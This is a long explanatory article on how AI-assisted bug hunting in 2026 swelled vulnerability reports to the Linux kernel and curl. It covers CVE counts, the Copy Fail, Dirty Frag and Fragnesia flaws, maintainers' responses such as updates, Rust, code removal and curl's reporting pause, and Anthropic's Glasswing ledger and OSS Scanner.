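In March, Kroah-Hartman told The Register that the bugs in the improved reports were tiny, not major. In a May talk, reported by ZDNet and quoted in Slashdot's *Rust Will Save Linux From AI, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman*, he said most kernel bugs were "tiny, minor stuff". One of his examples was a 15-year-old Bluetooth bug in which the code used a memory address without checking it. Another was in the code for the Xen virtual machine system, where "we forgot to unlock" after an error.

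Many of these small bugs are also wrongly labelled as security issues, as Luca Boccassi complained in the thread started by hanno. According to the kernel's documentation, quoted by Slashdot, most bugs reported to the security team are mislabelled in this way.

On 23 March, the first day of the Amsterdam conference where Kroah-Hartman gave his interviews, the security team received a report of a tiny bug that let any ordinary user take over most Linux machines.

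### CVEs per release

In late August, Kroah-Hartman posted a graph of CVEs fixed in each kernel version, to advertise a talk at Kernel Recipes, a developers' conference in Paris. News sites took slightly different numbers from it. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) gives about 500 per release from Linux 6.9 to 6.19, around 1,000 for 7.0 and more than 1,500 for 7.2. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* gives roughly 1,200 for 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for 7.2.

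On either reading, the count at least tripled within three releases, while the total number of changes grew by only about 20 per cent, according to Torvalds's estimate in May. A much larger share of the changes must therefore be what the CVE team considers possible security fixes.

The graph counts each bug in the release that fixes it, even if the bug is 15 years old, so it doesn't show that new versions are worse than old ones. When Jonathan Corbet mentioned having a similar graph, Kroah-Hartman replied that it was as if "some random tools got a bit better in finding bugs". He told another reader that version 5.15, from 2021, had introduced the most CVEs. A participant in the same thread pointed out that the graph leaves out how long each flaw had been in the kernel.

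Five hundred CVEs per release is about 60 a week. That matches the rate Melotti gave, but Kroah-Hartman's slides give a rate of 100 a week for 2025. One possible reason for the difference is that the CVE team was also assigning numbers to older fixes, which would count towards earlier releases.

Counts over shorter periods can also be misleading. In July the team published 432 kernel CVEs in about 31 hours, which alarmed subscribers to a public security mailing list. Kroah-Hartman explained that he had spent part of a weekend catching up on reviews after six weeks of conferences and holidays. The fixes had been waiting for weeks, so the jump was due to his schedule rather than a sudden discovery of bugs.

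Kroah-Hartman's graph doesn't show how serious the bugs are, because the kernel team assigns a CVE number to any fix that could conceivably affect security. One reader recalled graphs for curl in which very minor issues made up most of the increase, but Kroah-Hartman's graph has no such breakdown. Phoronix, quoted by Slashdot, describes the kernel's new CVEs as mostly lower-priority flaws, often in old or obscure drivers.

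Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release as AI bug hunters* reports a similar estimate for patches. Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, thought that a third to a half of the 648 networking patches in one cycle (roughly 215 to 325) were low-priority fixes, cleanups or clarifications prompted by AI.

Most CVEs also concern code that a given machine doesn't contain. Kroah-Hartman suggests automatically comparing the files each fix changes with the files used to build the machine's kernel. On a "normal" system, he says, this leaves about 10 per cent of CVEs to consider. For a release with 2,000 CVEs, that is still about 200, or more than 20 a week, compared with about 50 per release before. This check only shows whether the faulty code is on the machine, so someone still has to work out whether an attacker could reach it.

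David A. Wheeler (2026), in *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, defends the kernel team's practice of assigning CVE numbers generously. He works for the Linux Foundation but has no part in assigning the kernel's CVEs. He repeats the familiar argument that the developers can't know how everyone uses the kernel, and adds that AI is becoming very good at turning minor bugs into vulnerabilities. If so, a bug that was reasonable to dismiss two years ago may deserve a fix now.

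### "Don't panic"

Kroah-Hartman gave his Kernel Recipes talk on 22 September. The organisers, posting as Kernel Recipes (2026), summed up his main point as "DON'T PANIC".

Kroah-Hartman had been saying much the same all summer. In his August slides, he told people to "ignore the doom marketing" and compared the surge of bugs to Y2K, when programmers had to fix huge amounts of software that could not handle dates after 1999. Y2K caused little damage largely because people fixed software beforehand, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

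The August slides end with a warning of "a rough 18 months". In July he had written that it would take at least that long "to dig ourselves out of this mess", and that people "had BETTER be updating their systems" throughout, so his advice not to panic is meant for people who install the fixes.

### Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia

Three flaws that became public between 29 April and 13 May 2026 were serious because each let someone with an ordinary account gain full control of the machine.

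To exploit Copy Fail, an attacker first needs access to the machine, through either an account or another vulnerability. CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* quotes a researcher at the security company Rapid7 calling this "a large limiting factor". But an attacker can log in remotely, so Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher* is wrong to say Copy Fail requires physical access.

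According to Help Net Security's *Fragnesia*, the flaws are a greater risk on shared machines than on personal computers. Cloud companies often run different customers' programs in containers, which are separate compartments that share one kernel. A program that takes over the kernel can break out of its container and reach the other containers.

**Copy Fail** had been in the kernel since 2017. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, found it with the company's AI tool, Xint Code. Theori (2026) says the tool identified the flaw in one hour, but Lee had already worked out which part of the kernel to examine. Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* says only that he found it "in part" with the tool.

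According to Tenable, Lee reported the flaw on 23 March, and the fix entered the mainline on 1 April. The CVE team assigned the flaw a number on 22 April, and a week later Theori published the details with a working exploit.

The trouble arose between the fix and the publication. Most people get their kernel from a distribution, such as Debian or Red Hat, that packages Linux with other software. Many distributions keep an older kernel and copy selected fixes into it. CyberScoop reported that the major distributions had released patches before Theori published, but Tenable wrote that some had not yet shipped them.

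Critics asked why nobody had warned the distributions. Kroah-Hartman answered that the security team's role ends when a fix reaches Torvalds's tree and that the team never announces anything. He couldn't remember whether Lee's report included an exploit, because the team had received hundreds or even thousands of reports since then. In his view, this bug wasn't obviously special until Theori published the exploit.

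The CVE entry described a simplification of some encryption code and didn't mention that a user could take over the machine. Kroah-Hartman said the CVE team copies the text from the patch description because it has too many entries to write each one, and he admitted that the result is sometimes "horrid".

Kroah-Hartman pointed out that Copy Fail was one of the few CVEs for which the team had supplied a severity score. Solar Designer (2026) checked the records and reported in *CVE-2026-31431* that Sasha Levin had added scores to 168 kernel CVEs on the same day. The scores ranged from 7.1 to 9.8 out of 10, and Copy Fail had 7.8, so nobody could have picked it out by its score.

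Solar Designer wanted the kernel's developers to warn distributions privately about the few bugs that matter most, a week or at most two before the details become public. Kroah-Hartman doesn't want anyone to use the private list for such warnings, which he says causes more problems than it is worth. He wants everyone to install every stable release instead. That would have protected people from Copy Fail once the fix was in their release, even if nobody had recognised how dangerous the bug was.

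Attackers soon used the flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities within days. Hundreds more exploits appeared in the first five days. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck told CyberScoop that most looked like AI-made copies of the original. She called Theori's write-up "AI slop" that distracted from a real danger. Theori said AI had helped write the text and its staff had checked it for accuracy.

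**Dirty Frag** combined two flaws in the kernel's networking code. According to The Record's *Dirty Frag*, neither flaw alone was enough for a reliable attack, which supports Jones's warning about combined bugs. Hyunwoo Kim reported the flaws privately on 30 April, and the parties agreed to keep the details secret until 12 May.

Someone else published an exploit on 7 May. Kim then released his own write-up and exploit at the maintainers' request, before full patches were ready. Ubuntu and AlmaLinux had released updates by the next day, while several other distributions were still working on theirs.

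The other person, who gave the name Trevor, told iTnews (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*) that they had not known about the agreement. They had found the problem without AI, by reading a public code change. The leak thus came from the kernel's long-standing practice of posting fixes in public.

Slashdot lists Dirty Frag among the bugs discovered by AI, but neither The Record nor iTnews reports that Kim used AI to find it. AI did contribute indirectly, because Kim began the research after Copy Fail, a serious bug found with AI, and discovered a flaw in the same family.

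**Fragnesia** belongs to that family too. William Bowling of the security company Zellic found it with the company's AI auditing tool. Kim said the patch for one of the Dirty Frag flaws had "accidentally activated" the bug.

The people who found Fragnesia published an exploit for it on 13 May. A patch was on a public mailing list by then, but it had not reached Torvalds's tree or any stable release. Kroah-Hartman announced the CVE number the same day, although the CVE team normally waits until a fix has been released. Help Net Security reported in mid-May that nobody had yet seen attackers use the bug.

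AI therefore played a direct part in finding at least two of the three flaws, both of them real and serious. Kroah-Hartman described most findings as tiny, which is consistent with some being serious but wouldn't lead readers to expect it.

### How many flaws attackers use

Kroah-Hartman's summer slides show the mean time to exploit falling from 63 days to minus seven. The data probably comes from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, whose first and last figures match his.

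The slides give five days for 2024 and minus seven for 2026, but Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports Mandiant's figures as minus one for 2024 and an estimated minus seven for 2025, the year before the March 2026 interview. A negative number means that attacks began, on average, before a patch was available.

The figure is also weak evidence about kernel bugs, because Kutscher (2026) reports it in a passage of *M-Trends 2026* about routers and other network equipment that spies use to stay hidden. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, also writes that the company does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

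An average can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after a patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before one. The mean is

$$\frac{9\times 10-160}{10}=-7$$

days, although prompt updates could have prevented nine of the ten attacks.

Attackers are known to exploit only a small share of software flaws. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 per cent of all CVEs published in that time. The share was 1.9 per cent a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), and 2.7 per cent in late 2023.

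Attackers exploited 10 per cent more vulnerabilities than in the previous six months, but the share exploited fell because the number of CVEs grew by 45 per cent. The kernel's numbering policy also lowers the share without making anyone safer, because it gives CVEs to some harmless bugs.

Garrity's figures on how quickly attackers exploit vulnerabilities are mixed. Among exploited vulnerabilities, the median time from CVE publication to evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. But the share exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29 to 23 per cent. Attackers exploited about 200 vulnerabilities within a month of publication, a similar number to each of the two previous years.

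Garrity also found evidence of attacks on 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI, or 1.3 per cent. The range of uncertainty, calculated as for Kroah-Hartman's 60 patches, is about 0.8 to 2.2 per cent. AI-found flaws therefore seem about as likely to be exploited as others, at least so far. Many of them are recent, and Garrity warns that evidence of attacks often appears months or years after a flaw is published.

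These figures cover all kinds of software, and a third of the exploited flaws were in systems for managing websites. Nobody has published a separate rate for kernel bugs found with AI. VulnCheck sells information on which vulnerabilities to fix first, so it benefits from the view that only a few matter.

Even if very few kernel bugs are dangerous, they can become a problem as the total grows. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that one kernel CVE in 1,000 is as dangerous as Copy Fail. Developers would fix one such bug every two releases at 500 CVEs per release, and two per release at 2,000. The extra dangerous bugs were already in the kernel, so finding them makes people safer if the fixes reach users before attackers exploit the bugs.

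### Updates

Kroah-Hartman's main remedy is therefore to update continuously. In his July message, he told people who can't to pay a company for support or use a distribution such as Debian. He wrote "Good luck with that!" to those who update only when a flaw makes the news. He cited Android as proof that frequent updates can work for billions of devices, with one "very-overworked" developer in charge.

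Others on the list doubted that everyone could follow this advice. Jan Schaumann, who had started the discussion, had not seen it work in large organisations. Peter Gutmann described a product still on sale that ran a kernel from the 2016 Linux 4.9 series. Manufacturers often add custom code for unusual hardware and are afraid to change the kernel once everything works.

Wheeler replied that a system nobody can update is insecure. He expects the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to make many such devices illegal to sell, because it forbids selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Manufacturers have some reason to fear that updates will break things, but skipping them leaves the old kernels vulnerable.

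Research on the kernel's CVEs supports using a recent version. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) found that developers fix newer kernels sooner and leave CVEs unresolved in older ones. People who stay on an old kernel can therefore remain exposed for longer, even if they install each update promptly.

Updates could not have protected anyone in the first days of Fragnesia because there was no release to install. In such cases, limiting what an attacker can reach helps. In his slides, Kroah-Hartman advises administrators not to give untrusted users control over network settings (the CAP_NET_ADMIN permission). He also recommends switching off an option that stops the whole machine whenever the kernel prints a warning, since it can turn a minor bug into a crash.

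### Rust for new code

Kroah-Hartman also wants developers to write more of the kernel in Rust. Most of it is in C, which relies on programmers to check their own use of memory and to release the locks that stop two parts of the kernel from changing the same data at once. In Rust, many mistakes with memory or locks prevent the code from compiling.

In the kernel's Rust code, a programmer can't reach data protected by a lock without taking the lock, and Rust releases it automatically afterwards. Kroah-Hartman said in his May talk that Rust would eliminate 60 per cent of the kernel's bugs. He based this on the kinds of mistakes he sees, and Slashdot's extracts from the talk don't include a bug count to support the figure.

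Kroah-Hartman wants Rust used for new drivers and other new code, not for rewriting code that already works. Rust therefore can't do much about the current surge in bug reports, because the AI tools are finding bugs in millions of lines of existing C. But he said Rust had already helped improve the existing code, because developers had borrowed its ideas to clean up their C.

Rust code can have memory bugs too. According to a ZDNet passage quoted by a Slashdot reader, Kroah-Hartman gave the example of one of the first Rust components in the kernel, which displays a QR code after a crash. It had a memory bug because some of the code never checked the size of the space it was writing to.

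The 60 per cent also refers to the number of bugs, regardless of how dangerous they are. Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia were all logic errors, in which the code ran as written but the design was unsafe. Rust's automatic checks are better at catching a forgotten lock than errors like these. Rust might still help indirectly. Kroah-Hartman says reviewers of Rust code can leave routine checks to the compiler and concentrate on the logic.

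### Deleting old code

When hardly anyone uses a piece of code, maintainers can remove it, which takes less work than fixing its bugs. TechSpot reports that earlier in 2026 they removed a batch of old drivers and all the kernel's support for ISDN, a standard for digital telephone lines. Together these had contained dozens of CVEs.

*Kernel code removals driven by LLM-created security reports* lists further proposals to remove code for network cards that fit slots computers no longer have, an old network technology called ATM, and the protocols amateur radio operators use to exchange data. The maintainers said they proposed the removals because of the number of AI-generated reports. The request to delete vme_user in November followed the same reasoning.

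Deleting the drivers saves maintainers from triaging and fixing bugs that affect almost nobody, but it does little for the security of ordinary machines, most of which never ran the code. The few people who still use the hardware, such as radio amateurs, must maintain the code themselves or stay on an older kernel, which still contains the drivers and any unfixed bugs.

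## What the change means for smaller projects

Kroah-Hartman was less worried about the kernel than about smaller projects, which have fewer maintainers to share the reports. Christopher Robinson, his host on the OpenSSF podcast, was most concerned about projects with a single maintainer, who might lack the time or expertise to handle the reports.

The best figures come from curl, which lies between those extremes. It has about 176,000 lines of code, compared with the kernel's 40 million, and Stenberg (2026) lists seven people on its security team. Stenberg works on curl full-time and has paying support customers, so he is better placed than most maintainers of small projects. But curl also has an estimated thirty billion installations, which gives people more reason to search it for bugs.

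### The end of curl's bug bounty

curl used to pay a bounty to people who reported confirmed vulnerabilities. A false report cost its sender almost nothing, while the maintainers had to check every claim. In July 2025 Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, wrote that the AI slop was hurting and exhausting them.

He tried several remedies before giving up on the bounty, according to LWN's account of a talk he gave early in 2026. He began asking on the submission form whether the reporter had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Reporters he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little, but not enough.

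The curl project stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026. By then, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports, according to a passage from etn.se reprinted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (2026). Good reports kept arriving after the bounty ended, so the people who wrote them apparently had other reasons for searching curl for bugs.

### More than one report a day

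curl received seven reports in the second week of April and confirmed one as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. By late May the rate was more than one a day, four to five times that of 2024, wrote Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*.

For each report, he has to verify the claim and judge how serious it is. If the claim holds up, he writes a patch, works out when the bug was introduced, and writes a public advisory, all while corresponding with the reporter and the rest of the team. He was spending almost every day on this, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

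Accurate reports were no less work, because a maintainer can quickly reject an obviously false report, but somebody has to fix a real bug. Earlier in 2026, about 43 per cent of the reports to curl described bugs that were not vulnerabilities. In April, Stenberg put the share that were vulnerabilities at 15 or 16 per cent. If that share holds for the same reports, about two in five were neither. Invented bugs had become rare by then, so many of these were presumably duplicates or complaints about documented behaviour.

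By early May, curl had published 188 CVEs in its history. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for its next release in late May, and 18 by 12 June, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. In November, Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* and the posts around it put the total for 2026 at 81.

In May, Stenberg could still say that every curl vulnerability found in the last few years had been of low or medium severity. In the autumn, someone reported the first high-severity flaw since 2023. Stenberg (2026) announced in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that curl would bring its next release forward to 14 October to fix it and 21 less severe vulnerabilities. He later wrote that all of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI to some extent. The report of the high-severity flaw probably had too, so a project that had stopped reading AI reports could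 have missed it.

### Why one maintainer is hit harder

The number of reports a project gets depends more on how widely people use the software than on how many developers it has. By Tarreau's March estimate, the kernel's security list was getting 25 to 70 reports a week. curl gets at least seven a week and has less than half a per cent as much code. Per line of code, curl gets very roughly 20 to 60 times as many reports as the kernel's list, although people also report kernel bugs elsewhere.

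A single maintainer also loses the benefit of sharing a queue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person can deal with two reports a week and that reports arrive at random times. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time from a report's arrival to its completion, in weeks, is

$$T=\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

where *μ* is the number of reports the maintainer can handle each week and *λ* the number that arrive. With one report a week, the average is one week. With 1.8 a week it is five weeks, and with two or more the backlog grows without limit. At three a week, 52 reports would be waiting after a year.

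If seven such people share one queue and receive 12.6 reports a week, again 1.8 each, the same model gives an average time of about one week instead of five. This is because a report waits only when all seven are busy. Real teams do less well, since not everyone can handle every report, but the model shows how a small project can fall far behind with the same amount of work per person as a large one.

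The work and expense of finding and checking bugs have also changed. Stenberg says that demonstrating a bug used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "a prompt or two". The $10,000 search described in Kroah-Hartman's slides cost $50 per target. Maintainers who want a model's help checking the results must pay for it themselves unless a company gives them access, and they still have to read the answers.

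### Reports to other projects

Kroah-Hartman's own example is lsusb, a program that lists the USB devices connected to a computer. He told OpenSSF that people had tried to report its crashes as security bugs. A crash affects only the person who ran the program, so an attacker gains nothing from it, but someone still has to explain that to whoever reported it.

FreeRDP, free software for using a computer remotely, has had more serious bugs. Anthropic's (2026) list of published CVEs from its own searches includes 12 for FreeRDP, covering 11 separate findings, with four of the CVEs rated critical. It includes two for the Linux kernel, a much larger project. The list leaves out bugs whose details are still private, so it doesn't show which code is worse.

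Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, describes a more encouraging case: KIberschutz, his AI-assisted search of open source projects. It had reported 120 findings to 15 projects, or eight per project, and the maintainers had fixed 80 per cent of them. Anthropic had sent almost as many per project, 7.5 on average, but maintainers had patched only about 12 per cent of those, so the number of reports from one sender can't explain the difference. Cornelißen attributes his result to checking each finding and sending evidence that the maintainer can follow. However, many of Anthropic's reports were recent, and Cornelißen is describing the success of his own service.

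### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open source software, and Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has been auditing it. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that, as of 2 November, Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. The models had produced 37,966 findings in total, most of which Anthropic had not yet reported to anyone.

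In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity concluded that fixes had stalled. He calculated that the number of findings marked as fixed had risen by only 15 since early September, while the number of duplicates had risen from two to more than 1,600. The longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to report it first.

The 217 understates the number of fixes, though. Anthropic counts 629 reported flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, and Cornelißen explains that the 217 are those that the ledger also marks as fixed. In September, Garrity (2026) himself noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the larger count stood at 421. By that measure, maintainers released about 200 patches in two months, so their work had not stalled. Anthropic's count may contain mistakes, because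 the company relies on Claude to find some patches that maintainers release without an advisory.

Reports have continued to arrive much faster than fixes. According to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, and maintainers had patched 97 of them. By 2 November it had reported 5,087. Over those 23 weeks, it sent about 150 reports a week and maintainers released about 23 patches. The number of reports without a patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500, although some will turn out not to need one.

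In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that most reports were still within the 90 days that Anthropic normally allows before publishing details, and that it was probably missing some patches. Anthropic also acknowledged that it was adding work to an "already-overloaded security ecosystem" and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. The 90 days have now passed for the reports from May. But judging by the ledger, more than half of the reports had gone out since early September, so many are still within that period.

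Anthropic and maintainers also mean different things by a correct finding. Anthropic says that 94.2 per cent of the 6,376 findings checked by outside security firms were valid. That figure includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Both count as successes for the model, but a maintainer gains little from either. The rate covers only about a sixth of all findings.

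Severity ratings also give a maintainer little help in deciding which reports to read first if nearly every report is rated urgent. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

Anthropic can't keep up with its own checking either. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 candidate flaws by October, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The new service, OSS Scanner, sends reports to projects that volunteer, without waiting for human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, which excludes the maintainers Robinson was worried about.

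### What happened when curl signed up

curl joined OSS Scanner at the end of October. Early on 5 November it received 45 reports of vulnerabilities at once, along with 23 ordinary bugs. The scanner rated one of the 45 as medium severity and the rest as low.

| The maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
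| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last one had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. (VulnCheck and Poireault report six vulnerabilities and 19 rejections among 34 reports, but the maintainers had not finished their assessment at that point.)

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified something worth fixing, but only one in nine identified a vulnerability. Stenberg judged the reports to be high quality but thought far too many bugs were labeled as vulnerabilities. curl had also recently raised its threshold for calling a bug a vulnerability, so it might have counted a few more a year earlier.

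This also tested Kroah-Hartman's advice that small projects push back and tell reporters to "come with a patch", since the tools can write one. Many of the 45 reports included a patch. Stenberg found some of the patches almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he described the results.

### Running the models first

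Kroah-Hartman also advises running open models on one's own computer, fixing the bugs they find and sending the fixes to the projects concerned. His slides address this advice mainly to companies. Small projects would benefit if the companies that depend on them found and fixed the bugs, although the maintainers would still have to review the patches.

curl shows what a project can gain by searching its own code. It had made 200 to 300 fixes with the help of AI tools before someone scanned it with Claude Mythos Preview in May. That scan reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work the team accepted one, of low severity, and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three described limitations that were already in the documentation. The scan also found about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives.

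Stenberg's explanation is that the earlier tools had already found the easier bugs. But outsiders found dozens more vulnerabilities in the following months, so searching first did not stop the reports. curl's tools were also commercial services, so its results don't show how well a volunteer would do with a local model.

Kroah-Hartman also thinks models are fairly good at judging whether a bug matters for a particular use, if someone describes that use to them. The curl results are a reason for caution, because the models most often erred there in telling bugs from vulnerabilities.

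Kroah-Hartman recommends OpenSSF's guide *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* to maintainers who want more detailed advice. It isn't known how many small projects have adopted it or whether it has saved them time.

### Money from the AI companies

In March, seven companies gave $12.5 million through the Linux Foundation. Divided equally among the 680 projects to which Anthropic alone had reported flaws by November, that would come to about $18,400 each, enough to pay a developer for a few months at most. Nobody proposed dividing the money this way, and the figure is only meant to illustrate scale.

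Anthropic's May update lists two more kinds of support but gives no amounts. One is a partnership with Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF project, to help maintainers process and triage reports. The other is Claude for Open Source, which is for maintainers and contributors.

AI companies have mostly given curl more findings, which make it safer but also give the same few people more work. In the spring, Alpha-Omega offered Stenberg access to Mythos Preview. He signed the contract but was still waiting weeks later, and eventually someone else ran the scan for him. In June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, working in some form of cooperation with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and listed 22 issues. By the time Stenberg wrote about it, the curl team had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability.

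Stenberg would prefer that companies using curl buy support contracts so the project could pay more developers. He had little hope that they would, and he soon had more reason to doubt it after a month without vulnerability reports.

### Taking fewer reports, and more of them in public

curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Only paying customers could still get help with security problems, which might have persuaded worried companies to sign up, but none did.

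The pause was a success for the maintainers. They felt relief within days, went back to features and neglected parts of the code, and took some holiday. One person emailed Stenberg a report anyway, and he ignored it. Several other projects followed curl's example. When Stenberg ended the pause in August, he knew of no harm to users, though he said it was too early to be sure.

The pause probably delayed the work more than it reduced it. The next curl release fixed nine vulnerabilities, and the one after that fixed 22. Stenberg also belongs to security teams that took no break, and he saw no real slowdown there.

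In October he wrote that all of curl's key maintainers were overloaded. From the 26th, the project told people to report flaws of low or medium severity openly on GitHub and to keep only serious ones private. Over 90 per cent of recent reports were below the threshold for private reporting. The kernel's May rule goes further, because it depends on whether AI found the flaw rather than on how dangerous the flaw is.

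Stenberg accepts that attackers will get slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws, and hopes that in return outsiders will help assess reports and check fixes. People were already using AI tools to search the code near each published fix for similar mistakes, and he would rather they did so before the release than after.

The 45 reports from OSS Scanner were an early test of the new arrangement. Stenberg posted them over several days to spare his colleagues, and he says curl may leave the programme if the findings remain this trivial.
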